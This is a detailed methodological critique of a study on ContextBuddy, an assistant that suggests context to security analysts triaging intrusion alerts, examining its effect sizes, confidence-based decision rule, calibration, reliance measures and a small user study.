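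| Cohen's g | Corrections per reversal |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.14 (the screening tests) | 1.7 |
| 0.25 | 3 |
| 0.4 | 9 |
| 0.45 | 19 |
| 0.5 | No reversals at all |

Because a share cannot be greater than one, g stops at 0.5, which is assistant A's value. Assistant B has a g of 0.11.

This limit means that the values of 0.96, 1.0 and 4.84 that Singh and colleagues report cannot be standard Cohen's g, and no obvious substitute explains all three. They cannot all be the uncorrected share b / (b + c), because 4.84 is greater than one. They cannot all be the odds ratio b / c, because a ratio of 1.0 means an even split and the authors report 1.0 for a highly significant difference. All three values come from comparisons of one model with another, and the effect sizes for analysts with and without suggestions stay within the possible range. This is only slightly reassuring, because if the authors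 used the same faulty calculation throughout, a value could fall within the range and still be wrong. With the counts of corrections and reversals, anyone could calculate the correct g.

Even a correct g leaves out how often decisions changed. Nine corrections and one reversal in 1,000 alerts give the same g as 90 corrections and ten reversals, but accuracy rises by 0.8 percentage points in the first case and by 8 in the second. The two quantities combine simply:

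change in accuracy = 2g × (b + c) / number of alerts

An assistant can therefore raise accuracy by making more changes or by making better ones.

Pooling the simulated analysts in McNemar's test would make the p-values too small. The test treats each pair as separate evidence, but several analysts classified the same new alerts using the same classifiers. If one confusing flow misled three analysts and the same suggestion corrected all three, a pooled test would count three independent corrections instead of one. The gains on UNSW-NB15 are large enough that they would probably remain significant after an adjustment for this, but the smaller ones on HIKARI-2021 are less certain.

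### Did the choice of context cause the gain?

ContextBuddy is supposed to help by choosing the right context for each alert, but comparing analysts with and without suggestions doesn't isolate the effect of that choice. An analyst who takes a suggestion gets more context, a second classification, and the option of keeping whichever classification has higher confidence. Any of these could improve accuracy even if ContextBuddy chose the context badly.

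More context alone would probably help somewhat. XGBoost can mostly ignore features that are useless for a given decision, so an extra category seldom lowers accuracy much and sometimes contains the detail that separates two classes. Some categories contain too little information to help, such as the group of mostly obscure protocols in UNSW-NB15. But if most unread categories have some use, an assistant that picked among them at random would also raise average accuracy.

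The second classification can help even when it is no more accurate than the first. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that an analyst classifies 100 alerts before and after adding some context and gets 80 right each time. Both classifications are right on 70 alerts, only the first on ten, only the second on another ten, and neither on the last ten. The analyst keeps whichever classification is more confident. If that is the right one in 16 of the 20 cases where only one is right, the analyst makes eight corrections and two reversals and ends up with 86 right decisions. All of the gain comes from choosing between the two classifications, because the added context did not make the classifier more accurate on average.

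A control for this would give the analysts randomly chosen context under the same acceptance rule, but none of the simulation's conditions does so. The random condition randomises whether the analyst considers a suggestion, while the suggestion itself still comes from ContextBuddy. Considering half as many suggestions under the same rule should produce about half the gain of the "always" condition, whether the suggestions are useful or blind.

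It is also not entirely clear from the paper whether the random condition kept the confidence filter, but either way, comparing it with the "always" condition cannot show whether ContextBuddy chooses well. If the filter was kept, the comparison shows only what happens when analysts consider fewer suggestions. If the analysts instead adopted every new decision they reached, lower accuracy could be due to either the missed suggestions or the missing filter.

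This gap in the design is more serious because the analysts requested so much context on their own that ContextBuddy usually had little left to choose from. Unless they repeated many requests, they typically had one unread category left on HIKARI-2021 and two on UNSW-NB15. A random picker would have to make the same suggestion as ContextBuddy when one category was left, and would match it half the time when there were two.

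However, alerts may vary widely around this average. On some, an analyst may have stopped after two or three categories, leaving six or more for the assistant to choose from. If most corrections came from those alerts, the assistant's choice of category could have mattered a great deal. Breaking down the corrections by the number of unread categories would help show whether it did.

The missing controls would take little work to add, because the researchers had already trained the classifiers for different combinations of categories. One control would suggest a random unread category. Another would let the analyst's own policy make one more request, to test whether the analysts had simply stopped too early. A third would give the analyst every remaining category. If full context produced the same accuracy as ContextBuddy's suggestions, the simulated analysts could have gained as much by reading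 everything. The suggestions might still help human analysts, who, unlike the simulated ones, need time to read everything.

The assistant's higher accuracy when running alone is only weak evidence that its choices were good, because it may have read more categories than the analysts did.

Singh and colleagues do not report comparing an analyst who has suggestions with the assistant working alone, so the reported gains don't show whether the analyst contributed anything to the team. Suppose the analyst gets 75% of alerts right, the assistant 85%, and the two together 82%. The analyst has gained seven percentage points, but a SOC interested only in accuracy would do better to use the assistant alone. If the two together reached 90% instead, they would be correcting each other's errors, which is the usual argument for combining them.

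## Correct decisions that turned wrong after a suggestion

The suggestions raised average accuracy, but they also spoiled a few decisions. Singh and colleagues counted about 15 of these reversals:

| | HIKARI-2021 | UNSW-NB15 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless flow relabelled as an attack | 1 | 10 | 11 |
| Attack relabelled as harmless | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| All reversals | 2 | 13 | 15 |

The paper describes the four cases in the second row as changes from true positive to true negative. This must be a mistake, because new context can change the analyst's label but not whether the flow was an attack. An attack that the analyst first recognised and then dismissed is a false negative.

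In both kinds of reversal, the analyst switched between a harmless label and a hostile one. UNSW-NB15 has several attack classes, so an analyst could also label an exploit correctly and then change the label to backdoor. The count includes no such cases. Either Singh and colleagues left them out or none occurred, which would be surprising given how poorly the analysts did on those two classes.

### Fifteen out of how many?

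Singh and colleagues don't say how many decisions the 15 reversals came from. Each dataset had ten subsets of 100 new alerts. If three analysts of each of the three learning types classified every alert, each condition had 9,000 decisions per dataset (10 × 100 × 9). If each subset had only three analysts in total, each condition had 3,000.

It is also unclear which of the six conditions with suggestions the count covers. An analyst whose initial confidence was 0.55 would qualify for a suggestion under all four thresholds and in the "always" condition, so one bad suggestion could produce five reversals. If the count is a total across all six conditions, the 13 reversals on UNSW-NB15 might come from only a few flows.

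The count of 15 reversals probably leaves out the random condition, unless the lowest effect size reported there came from a comparison with very few changes. That value was a Cohen's g of 0.20, which means seven corrections for every three reversals. A split that uneven becomes statistically significant at about 30 changed decisions, nine of them reversals, so one such result would account for more than half of the 15. For the threshold conditions, the paper reports a g of at least 0.4, or nine or more corrections per reversal.

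The choice of denominator matters at least as much as the choice of conditions. These are possible rates for UNSW-NB15, where only the 13 reversals come from the paper and every denominator after the first rests on an invented figure:

| Reversals as a share of | Number | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| All decisions in one condition | 9,000 | 0.14% |
| Decisions that were right at first, if 80% were | 7,200 | 0.18% |
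| Accepted suggestions, if there were 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.3% |
| Corrections and reversals together, if accuracy rose by five points | 476 | 2.7% |

The first rate is useful for planning because it gives the number of correct decisions that can be expected to turn wrong in a day's alerts. The second is the risk that a decision that was already right will turn wrong. The third is closest to what an analyst would want to know when a suggestion appears, but the paper has the least information for calculating it. Most of the 9,000 decisions were nearly certain from the start and unlikely to change, so they make the first two rates look low. For the same reason, comparing 0.14% with the 7% found among pathologists doesn't show that simulated analysts are fifty times safer.

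The two kinds of reversal also need separate denominators, because only an attack that the analyst had recognised can become a missed attack. Suppose the analysts had correctly dismissed 6,500 harmless flows and recognised 700 attacks. The ten new false alarms would be 0.15% of the correct dismissals, and the three new missed attacks would be 0.43% of the recognised attacks. Although false alarms were the more common reversal, analysts would have been nearly three times as likely to reverse a correct decision about an attack as one about a harmless flow. With only three new missed attacks, the true rate could easily be half or double 0.43%.

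The reversals still look few compared with the benefits. On HIKARI-2021, Singh and colleagues report that suggestions cut false positives by 35% to 80%, and that analysts newly mistook only one harmless flow for an attack. But the number of reversals depends heavily on the rule for when an analyst could change its decision.

### Keeping the more confident decision

After reading the suggested context, a simulated analyst kept whichever of its two decisions had the higher confidence. Two constructed alerts, both harmless, show how this rule can replace a correct decision with a wrong one.

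On the first alert, the analyst working alone labels the flow benign with a confidence of 0.62. With the suggested context, the classifier labels it probing with a confidence of 0.71. The analyst switches because 0.71 is higher, and a correct dismissal becomes a false alarm. A real classifier made a similar error on a harmless flow that Singh and colleagues later chose for their user study, labelling it probing with a probability of 0.56.

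On the second alert, the analyst alone labels the flow an attack with a probability of 0.70. With more context, the classifier labels it benign with a probability of 0.60, which leaves only 0.40 for all attacks combined. The analyst keeps the first answer because 0.70 is higher than 0.60, but that estimate predates the latest evidence, which makes an attack less likely.

Singh and colleagues acknowledge that an analyst will sometimes keep a wrong decision because the right one came with lower confidence. They also say the procedure reflects the realistic constraint that analysts cannot "unsee" context once they have it. On the second alert, however, the rule comes close to letting the analyst unsee the context, because it restores the answer and confidence the analyst had before looking at it.

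For an ideal classifier, meaning one whose probabilities are exactly right given the information it has, the rule is a mistake. Write x for the context the analyst has already read, z for the suggested context and y for the class. The first probability is an average over everything the suggested context might have shown:

P(y | x) = Σ P(z | x) × P(y | x, z)

Once the analyst has read z, the average no longer applies. A label y is now right with probability P(y | x, z), so the best choice is the label with the highest probability, even if that probability is lower than the earlier confidence.

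Suppose the analyst thinks a flow is an attack with a probability of 0.70, and the suggested context can come out in two ways. Three times in four it looks suspicious, and the probability of an attack rises to 0.80. One time in four it looks ordinary, and the probability falls to 0.40. (The average is still 0.70, as it must be.) Over 1,000 such alerts:

| | Right when context looks suspicious (750 alerts) | Right when it looks ordinary (250 alerts) | Total right |
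|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the context | 600 | 100 | 700 |
| Always follow the newer classification | 600 | 150 | 750 |
| Keep the more confident decision | 600 | 100 | 700 |

When the context looks ordinary, the newer classification is benign with 0.60 confidence. This is below 0.70, so the rule discards it and the analyst gains nothing from the extra reading. The same happens whenever useful information lowers confidence.

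An analyst can have good reason to keep treating the flow as an attack at 0.40 if missing an attack is worse than escalating needlessly. If it is ten times as bad, the analyst should escalate whenever the probability of an attack is above 1/11, or about 9%. That policy would also escalate many flows that the classifier had called benign from the beginning. The confidence rule doesn't account for how bad each error is, and it would equally keep a "benign" label despite new signs of an attack.

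The rule makes sense only if the classifiers are imperfect, which they are. A classifier that sees more columns can do worse on some alerts because it has learned accidental patterns in the added data, so an analyst might reasonably distrust the newer answer. The more confident answer isn't necessarily better, because the flaws that make the newer classifier's labels unreliable may also inflate its confidence.

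### Reversals from good decisions

An analyst who used an ideal classifier perfectly would still produce reversals. In the example with 1,000 alerts, always following the newer classification changes 250 decisions from attack to benign. Of these changes, 150 are corrections because the flows are harmless, and 100 are reversals because the flows are attacks, which the analyst now misses. The analyst could not avoid the reversals without also giving up the corrections, because the 250 flows looked alike.

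One reversal is therefore weak evidence about the quality of the analyst's judgement. Singh and colleagues take the 15 reversals they counted as a sign that analysts adopted suggestions uncritically, based on confidence. That could be true, but the count would be much the same if every change had been reasonable and a few had turned out wrong.

Some reversals are expected even when changing the decision was reasonable, and their number can be calculated. If an analyst changes a decision at a confidence of 0.9 and the probabilities are accurate, the change will be right nine times in ten. With two classes, the tenth change is a reversal, while with more classes it may replace one wrong label with another. Classifiers with accurate probabilities would give nine corrections per reversal, the minimum that the paper reports for the threshold conditions, if the average confidence of the changed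 decisions were 0.9. If the average was 0.98, a ratio of nine to one would be poor. Singh and colleagues could check this by adding up the probability that the fuller classifier gave to the first label in each changed decision and comparing the total with the number of reversals they observed.

A low count of reversals can also come from excessive caution. In the same example, the confidence rule produces no reversals but 50 fewer correct decisions than following the context would.

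### Calibration

Comparing 0.62 with 0.71 assumes that both scores are well calibrated. *Classifier Calibration at Scale* (Manokhin and Grønhaug, 2026) defines calibration as the degree to which a classifier's scores match real probabilities. Among cases scored 0.8 for a class, for example, about 80% should belong to it. A classifier can rank alerts very well and still be badly calibrated. If every alert scored 0.99 should have been scored 0.85, the order of the alerts is unaffected.

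The confidence rule requires both classifiers' confidence scores to be calibrated, or at least off by the same amount. Suppose the first classifier's decisions at a confidence of 0.62 are right 68% of the time, while the second's at 0.71 are right 60% of the time. The rule then selects the second classifier's decision, which is less likely to be right. Singh and colleagues don't report checking the calibration of any of their classifiers.

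Their classifiers are boosted trees, and the evidence on how well these are calibrated is mixed. *Obtaining Calibrated Probabilities from Boosting* (2012) showed that an older form of boosting pushed predictions away from 0 and 1, making the model underconfident. XGBoost works differently and is often overconfident. Manokhin (2026), in *The Manokhin Probability Matrix*, analysed 21 classifiers on 30 two-class tasks, each with five splits of the data. XGBoost's raw probabilities failed a statistical test of calibration in 96.7% of the 150 runs, compared with 40% for CatBoost, a rival boosting method. With thousands of test cases, quite small errors can cause a failure, so the percentage shows how common miscalibration was but not how severe. A correction fitted after training removed most of the miscalibration, reducing the average test statistic from 8.70 to 1.26, where values above 1.96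 count as miscalibrated.

Other researchers have found XGBoost well calibrated. In *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026), a study of kidney disease, it had the smallest calibration error of five models before any correction, though it made so few mistakes on that dataset that there was little room for miscalibration. *Calibration Meets Reality* (2025) also reports good calibration before correction and warns that correcting an already calibrated model can make it worse. *Well-Calibrated Probabilistic Predictive Maintenance using Venn-Abers* (2023), which predicted rare machine failures, seems closest to alert triage. It found XGBoost fairly well calibrated overall but slightly overconfident when predicting the rare class.

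These results can probably all be true, because calibration depends on how a model fits its data. *Towards reliable predictive analytics* (2023) compares several boosted models and finds that an overfitted model gives probabilities that are too extreme, while an underfitted one gives probabilities too close to the average. This matters for ContextBuddy because a classifier with more columns can overfit more easily. Its confidence could then rise with each added category even when the category contains nothing useful, and the rule would favour the newer decision without good reason.

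The balanced training data cause a more specific problem, because the test alerts kept the original class proportions. The fuller classifier labels one flow probing with probability 0.71. If it is perfectly calibrated on the balanced data and the remaining 0.29 is all for benign, the odds of probing are 0.71 / 0.29, or about 2.4 to 1. If benign flows are 50 times as common as probes in the test data, those odds fall by a factor of 50, which leaves a probability of about 5% for probing and 95% for benign. With probabilities corrected this way, the analyst would not have changed its decision.

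This error always makes rare classes look more likely than they are. If attacks are rarer than harmless flows, it should produce false alarms, and 11 of the 15 reversals were false alarms. But harmless flows also gave the analysts more opportunities for this kind of reversal, so the count can't show how much the balanced training contributed.

### What happens when people follow the more confident answer

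In *Optimally interacting minds*, Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues (2010) asked pairs of people to make a visual judgement together. Pairs whose members were about equally good at the task did better than either member alone if they could talk freely, while very unequal pairs did worse than their better member. To explain this, the researchers proposed that the partners told each other how confident they were.

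Koriat (2012), in *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?*, tested pairs whose members did not discuss their answers. He had 38 people do the task alone and rate their confidence, then paired them afterwards and took the more confident answer from each pair. These answers were correct 69.9% of the time, compared with 67.8% for the better member of the pair. The gain was small, but it appeared in 18 of the 19 pairs.

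Koriat then included items that most people get wrong, such as two irregular lines in which the longer one looks shorter. On these line items, the better participant in each pair was right 25% of the time. The more confident participant's answer was right only 17% of the time, so relying on confidence did worse than relying on even the weaker participant. According to Koriat, confidence depends on how consistently the cues that come to mind favour an answer. Most people share those cues, so when the cues mislead, the people who are wrong are also the most confident.

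Koriat's last experiment, in which each person made the same judgement twice, a week apart, is the closest match to a simulated analyst. Taking the more confident of the two answers raised accuracy from 81.2% to 82.5% on items that most people got right, and lowered it from 25.0% to 24.1% on the misleading ones, a drop that could be due to chance. The effects were weaker because a person's two answers tend to agree. The simulated analyst's two classifications also share most of their information, but the analyst, unlike Koriat's participants, learns something new before the second one.

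The parallel suggests that if an attacker has made malicious traffic resemble ordinary web browsing, several context categories may all look harmless, and each one could make a classifier more confident in the wrong label. The rule would then work well on typical alerts but fail on the disguised attacks that a SOC most wants to catch. Four missed attacks are too few to tell whether this happened in the simulation.

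Averaging is a possible alternative. Litvinova, Herzog and Hertwig (2016) concluded that averaging two confidence judgements by the same person is safer than taking the higher one when the kind of environment is unknown. With only two classes, averaging the probabilities leads to the same decision as the confidence rule, but with more classes the decisions can differ. Suppose the probabilities of benign and probing on the first constructed alert were 0.62 and 0.10 before the suggestion, and 0.27 and 0.71 after it. Benign averages 0.445 and probing 0.405, so the analyst would rightly stay with benign. Singh and colleagues could test averaging on their existing results, as well as a rule of always following the newer classification, and count the corrections and reversals under each rule.

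### Measures of appropriate reliance

Research on AI advice has its own vocabulary for good and bad changes of mind. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed a measure that requires three records for each case: the person's first decision, the AI's advice and the final decision. Cases in which the advice agrees with the first decision don't count, because one can't tell whom the person relied on. The others give two ratios, which *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) writes out in full:

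relative AI reliance = corrections / cases where the person was wrong and the advice right

relative self-reliance = first decisions kept / cases where the person was right and the advice wrong

The second ratio, self-reliance, is the share of correct decisions that analysts kept after seeing a wrong suggestion, and reversals make up the remainder. Calculating it requires the number of times an analyst who was right saw a wrong suggestion, which is missing for the 15 reversals. If the fuller classification was wrong on 20 alerts that the UNSW-NB15 analysts had got right, 13 reversals would mean a self-reliance of 35%. If it was wrong on 200, self-reliance would be 93.5%.

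ContextBuddy suggests which category of context to read. A category is neither right nor wrong, so the ratios don't apply to it directly. For a simulated analyst, an experimenter can treat the second classification as the advice. A human analyst who reads the suggested data forms a new opinion without receiving a verdict, so to calculate the ratios, an experimenter would have to decide separately which suggestions were good.

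Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, object to judging reliance by outcomes. A person deciding whether to follow advice knows at most how likely it is to be right. If the AI is right nine times in ten on similar cases and the person six times in ten, following the AI is sensible, even in the case it gets wrong. The usual definition counts that case as over-reliance. This can lead to contradictory diagnoses. When a team does worse than the AI alone, people apparently should have followed the AI more, yet an analysis of the errors may find that they accepted too much wrong advice.

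Guo and colleagues instead compare people with a rational decision-maker who has the same information. They divide the shortfall into reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too seldom, and discrimination loss, which comes from following it the right number of times but on the wrong cases. Suppose an analyst's first and second classifications are each right on 80 of 100 alerts, and the analyst gets 86 right by switching between them ten times. Suppose also that a rational decision-maker would switch ten times and get 88 right. Combining the classifications could then have added eight correct answers, and the analyst missed two of them. That 25% shortfall is all discrimination loss, so telling this analyst to trust the assistant less would not help.

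Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which people answered law-school admission questions with AI advice. Bansal and colleagues had suggested that explanations made participants over-rely on the AI. Guo and colleagues agree that participants followed the AI more often than was ideal, but found that this lowered their performance very little. Most of the loss came from accepting the advice on the wrong questions. The method needs an estimate of how well a rational decision-maker could do. That estimate is uncertain for rich information such as text, so they calculate upper and lower bounds.

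### Explanations as a remedy

Singh and colleagues conclude from the reversals that ContextBuddy must give analysts explanations, so that they can judge when not to follow its suggestions. The simulation could not test this, because its simulated analysts only compare two confidence values and cannot read explanations.

The proposed explanations use SHAP, a method that divides a classifier's output among its input features to show how far each one pushed the result towards or away from a class. For the harmless flow relabelled as probing, a SHAP chart would show which features pointed to probing. An experienced analyst might notice that the company's own vulnerability scanner produces the same pattern and keep the original decision. But the chart shows how the classifier reached its result, and it does so just as clearly when the classifier is wrong. It also does not correct a confidence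 of 0.71 that should have been 0.05.

Guo and colleagues argue that an explanation adds no information beyond the case itself and the AI's output, so it would never change the decision of a rational person who already made perfect use of both. Explanations could still help real people, who don't use that information perfectly, but the experiments that Schemmer and colleagues reviewed found positive effects, negative effects and no effect. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that, compared with feature-based explanations, explanations that included examples made people more likely to accept correct advice but worse at resisting wrong advice.

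Guo and colleagues suggest telling people when the AI tends to be right instead of describing how it decides. For example, ContextBuddy could show analysts a note that in past cases where header information changed a decision from benign to probing, the flow was harmless six times in ten.

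## Thirteen people using the same assistant

After the simulation, Singh and colleagues had 13 people classify network flows with and without suggestions from the GAIL_ALL version of ContextBuddy. Twelve of them had no experience with intrusion detection systems. The participants classified 65.4% of alerts correctly without suggestions and 86.5% with them, a larger gain than either of the main gains in the simulation. However, the assistant gave the simulated analysts extra context, while it reduced the information shown to the human participants.

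### Three versions of the task

The study was within-subject, meaning that every participant worked under every condition. This prevents a difference in skill between two groups from passing for an effect of the assistant. Each condition had four alerts:

| Condition | What the participant saw |
|---|---|
| All features | Every feature of the flow |
| One-time suggestions | Only the features that ContextBuddy suggested |
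| Adjustable suggestions | The suggested features, which the participant could change |

The researchers chose the 12 alerts so that half were hard. The classifier had labelled three attacks and three harmless flows correctly. It had mistaken three other harmless flows for attacks and missed three other attacks.

Participants chose from six classes, two of which, "Benign" and "Background", mean harmless traffic. Someone who labelled a benign flow "Background" therefore gave a wrong answer, although a SOC analyst would have dismissed the alert either way.

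### How SHAP divides a prediction among features

In all three conditions, participants also saw a SHAP explanation. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) bases this method on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's earnings among its members. Here the features are the team, and the earnings are the difference between the classifier's output for this flow and its average output.

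Suppose a classifier gives flows an average probability of 0.20 of being probing. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) For one flow, knowing only the packet rate raises the probability to 0.40, knowing only the payload size raises it to 0.30, and knowing both raises it to 0.70. How much each feature adds depends on which one comes first:

| Order | Packet rate adds | Payload size adds |
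|---|---|---|
| Packet rate first | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Payload size first | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Average (the SHAP value) | 0.30 | 0.20 |

The two SHAP values add up to 0.50, which is exactly the rise from 0.20 to 0.70. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) calls methods with this property additive. With n features, the value for feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

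The sum runs over every set S of the other features, and v(S) is the expected output when only the features in S are known. The first bracket is the fraction of all possible feature orders in which exactly the features in S come before feature i, and the second is the change in expected output when feature i is added to S.

Thirty features have over a billion subsets, so software rarely works through them one by one. For classifiers made of decision trees, a variant called TreeSHAP computes the exact values much faster. *Multi-Level Distributional Entropy from Flow Summary Statistics for Explainable Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) cites a review that found that TreeSHAP is the dominant explanation method for such classifiers in industrial intrusion detection.

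Each class has its own set of SHAP values. Because the probabilities of the six classes must add up to one, a feature that raises the probability of probing by 0.30 lowers the others by 0.30 in total. The participants' screen used these values as evidence for and against each class and did not recommend a class.

This kind of display comes from Tim Miller's idea of "evaluative AI", set out in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI! Hypothesis-driven decision support* (2023). Miller proposed that a person should choose which hypotheses to examine, and the AI should supply the evidence for and against each one.

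Experiments on the idea have had conflicting results. In *Towards the New XAI*, which ContextBuddy's first author co-wrote, Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) asked people to judge whether houses would sell for a low, medium or high price. Those who saw evidence on all three options made better decisions than those who saw a recommendation with its evidence, and they followed wrong predictions less often. In *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, Kornowicz (2024) used SHAP evidence in a task about people's incomes, included a group with no AI, and found no significant improvement. Participants engaged with the evidence only superficially.

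*Forensic-Oriented Intrusion Detection Using Synthetic Network Traffic Data and Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that SHAP values measure a statistical relationship between features and predictions, not a causal one. A participant who doesn't know what normal traffic looks like has little basis for questioning those values when the classifier is wrong.

Participants saw this evidence both with and without suggestions, so the study can't show whether SHAP helped them. It compares two amounts of information, both presented with the same kind of explanation.

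### Adding context and taking it away

In the simulation, an analyst had already chosen some categories and classified the alert when a suggestion added another category. This tests whether extra context is worth reading. The thirteen people started with all the categories, and the suggestion removed most of them before they made any decision, which tests whether people decide better when they have less to read.

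An ideal reader would ignore useless information, so removing information could never help them. The improvement people showed must therefore come from a limitation in either the people or the classifier behind the evidence.

ContextBuddy is meant to address the limitation in people. A participant who sees dozens of unfamiliar features, each with a bar for or against six classes, may focus on one that is striking but irrelevant. Showing fewer features reduces the chance of such mistakes.

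But a shorter list may also have changed the evidence. If the SHAP values under suggestions came from a classifier that used only the suggested features, it could favour a different class than a classifier that used all the features. Participants might then have improved because the bars pointed to the right answer more often, even if they read the bars no more carefully. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter could keep the evidence from the full classifier and hide the features that ContextBuddy did not suggest. Another useful control would be a random selection of the same number of features.

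The risks also differ. Misleading information could lead a simulated analyst to a wrong decision, while a person with a shortened list could go wrong because the list left out the feature that mattered. That person would have no sign that anything was missing.

### Accuracy and time

Each condition produced 52 decisions, 13 people times four alerts. The counts below follow from the reported percentages, with one alert of each hard type in every condition:

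| Alerts | All features | One-time suggestions | Adjustable suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier was right (26 decisions) | 23 | 26 | 26 |
| Harmless, but classifier said attack (13) | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| Attack that classifier missed (13) | 11 | 12 | 8 |
| All correct decisions (52) | 34 | 45 | 34 |
| Accuracy | 65.4% | 86.5% | 65.4% |

According to the abstract, non-experts using ContextBuddy "improved classification accuracy by 21.1%". That figure is in percentage points. Accuracy rose from 65.4% to 86.5%, so participants made 32% more correct decisions. The average participant went from classifying about 2.6 of four alerts correctly to about 3.5.

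The participants also took 24% less time per alert (p = 0.01), so slower work does not explain their accuracy. At that rate, a person could get through about 32% more alerts in an hour. Some time saving is unsurprising when there is less on the screen. In a SOC, the time saved would also depend on how often analysts went back to check what the assistant had left out.

Singh and colleagues also collected ratings of confidence, trust and workload, but their main claims about people cover only accuracy and time. Ratings would be weaker evidence, since a person can feel well supported while being wrong. *Human-Centered Explainable AI for Security Enhancement* (2026), which tested a SHAP-based intrusion detector with 15 participants, also relied on self-reported data. Its planned future work includes measuring how people actually rely on the system.

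The reported p-value for the effect on accuracy is 0.008, and the abstract also gives a power of 0.8. Power is the probability that a study of a given size will detect an effect of a given size. Researchers normally calculate it beforehand to decide how many people to recruit, but Singh and colleagues calculated it afterwards. Power calculated from the effect a study found is just the p-value in another form. For a simple two-sided test, a p-value of 0.008 corresponds to a power of about 0.76, so the 0.8 adds almost no information and doesn't show that 13 people were enough.

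The assistant working alone classified nine of the 12 alerts (75%) correctly. This does not establish that people and the assistant together did better than the assistant alone, because the 75% covers all 12 alerts, while the 86.5% covers only those that participants judged with one-time suggestions. The assistant's three errors were all on harmless flows, one that the classifier had labelled correctly and two that it had mislabelled. On a set of four alerts with one of each type, the assistant could therefore have scored anything from 50% to 100%, and at 100% it would have done better alone than with the participants.

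### Most of the gain came from one kind of alert

With one-time suggestions, participants made 11 more correct decisions than with all features. Seven of the 11 were on harmless flows that the classifier had called attacks. Without flows of that type, accuracy rises from 87% to 97%, a gain of about ten points, compared with 21 when they are included.

Nobody classified such a flow correctly with all the features on screen, but 11 of 13 answers were right on the attacks that the classifier had missed. One explanation is that people who are unsure whether a flow is an attack prefer to say that it is. That would make them right on difficult attacks and wrong on difficult harmless flows, whatever their skill. The preference would be sensible in security, though it leads to needless escalations. Suggestions seem to have weakened it without making participants miss more attacks, since with suggestions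 they got 12 of 13 right on the attacks that the classifier had missed.

This is the study's most encouraging result, because false alarms take up so much of a SOC's time. Although the 13 answers are good evidence of how people read this one flow, they are very little evidence of how people read others. Even with suggestions, six of the 13 answers were wrong, which is a poor result if the suggested evidence pointed to the right class and a good one if it did not.

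The size of the gain also depends on the share of hard alerts. The simulated analysts seldom erred on HIKARI-2021, so a sample in which the classifier is wrong half the time is very different from the ordinary stream of alerts. If the classifier were right on 97% of alerts and people performed on each kind as they did in the study, suggestions would raise accuracy by about 12 points, almost entirely on alerts the classifier had got right. In the study, the difference on those alerts was only three decisions, with 23 correct without suggestions and 26 with them.

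Choosing alerts because a classifier failed on them also makes anything compared with the classifier look better. The classifier was right on six of the 12 alerts by design. The assistant corrected four of the classifier's six errors and made one new error on the other six alerts, so it was right on nine. If those rates held where the classifier was 97% accurate, the assistant would correct errors in 2% of all decisions and introduce errors in 16%. The real rate of new errors must be far lower, because the assistant did well by itself on the much larger set of simulated alerts. But 12 alerts, half of them picked for difficulty, are not enough to estimate that rate.

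### Suggestions that participants could change

When people could adjust the suggestions, accuracy fell back to 65.4%, the same as with all features, even though they could have left the suggestions alone. The drop amounted to 11 correct decisions, all on hard alerts: seven on the harmless flow that looked like an attack and four on the missed attack.

The study can't show that the ability to adjust caused this. The adjustable condition always came last, so any tiredness would have lowered its scores and any practice would have raised them. It also had its own four alerts, which may have been harder. The assistant got only one of the three misleading harmless flows right. If participants saw that flow with one-time suggestions and one of the other two in the adjustable condition, that alone would explain the drop from seven correct answers to none.

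The participants' feedback suggests another possible reason. They mentioned the problem of interpreting two versions of the evidence for the same alert when the versions conflicted. Conflicts are likely when people can change the features, because a SHAP value depends on which other features the classifier has. In the invented example above, the packet rate adds 0.30 to the probability of probing, but only 0.20 if the payload size is removed. A participant who removes one feature may therefore see the bars for several others change, and perhaps the favoured class as well.

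Simulated analysts settled these conflicts by keeping the more confident classification. The participants had no such rule, and 12 of the 13 lacked the experience to judge which features deserved more weight. An analyst who knew the network might use the same control well, for example by removing a port number that a company's own software uses in an unusual way.

A fair test would show each alert with one-time suggestions to some participants and with adjustable suggestions to others, and would vary which type came first. It would also record what participants changed. If those who changed nothing did as badly as the rest, the alerts would be the cause.

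### Why the study cannot count reversals

Singh and colleagues found the 15 reversals by comparing the simulation's decisions before and after each suggestion. The human participants gave only one answer per alert, after seeing whatever their condition showed them, so there is no record of anyone changing a correct decision. On attacks that the classifier had missed, they gave 11 correct answers with all features and eight with adjustable suggestions. This difference can't be counted as three reversals, because the participants judged different attacks in the two conditions.

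An older experiment shows how much a study can miss if it doesn't record participants' answers before they get help. In *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing*, Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy (2019) gave 102 students descriptions of people whom a classifier had predicted to earn more than $50,000 a year. The students decided whether each prediction was right, first with the classifier's confidence score and then again with a SHAP chart added. Their accuracy was 59% before the chart and 61% after it, which was not a significant difference (p = 0.346).

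The students seem to have taken the chart into account, since they changed roughly one answer in seven after seeing it, but nearly half of those changes were for the worse. These figures are estimates, because Weerts and colleagues don't list the changed answers. They report a McNemar statistic of 0.890 from 978 pairs of answers, which fits about 74 changes from wrong to right and 62 from right to wrong.

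In a second experiment, 57 participants judged predictions about school pupils' grades, and those given the chart saw it from the start. Accuracy again did not differ significantly, but the chart did change the reasons people gave. For one pupil, 11 of the 29 participants who saw a large SHAP value for absences mentioned them, compared with two of the 20 without the chart.

Asking for two answers would be harder in a study of narrowed information. Participants who had already seen all the features would remember them when the screen showed only the suggested ones, so their second answers would still draw on the full view. It would work better to have participants answer first from the suggested features and then again with everything visible. An answer that changed from wrong to correct would show that the shorter list had hidden something useful, and one that changed from correct to wrong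 would show that the list had kept out a distraction.

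## Professional analysts and an AI agent with planted errors

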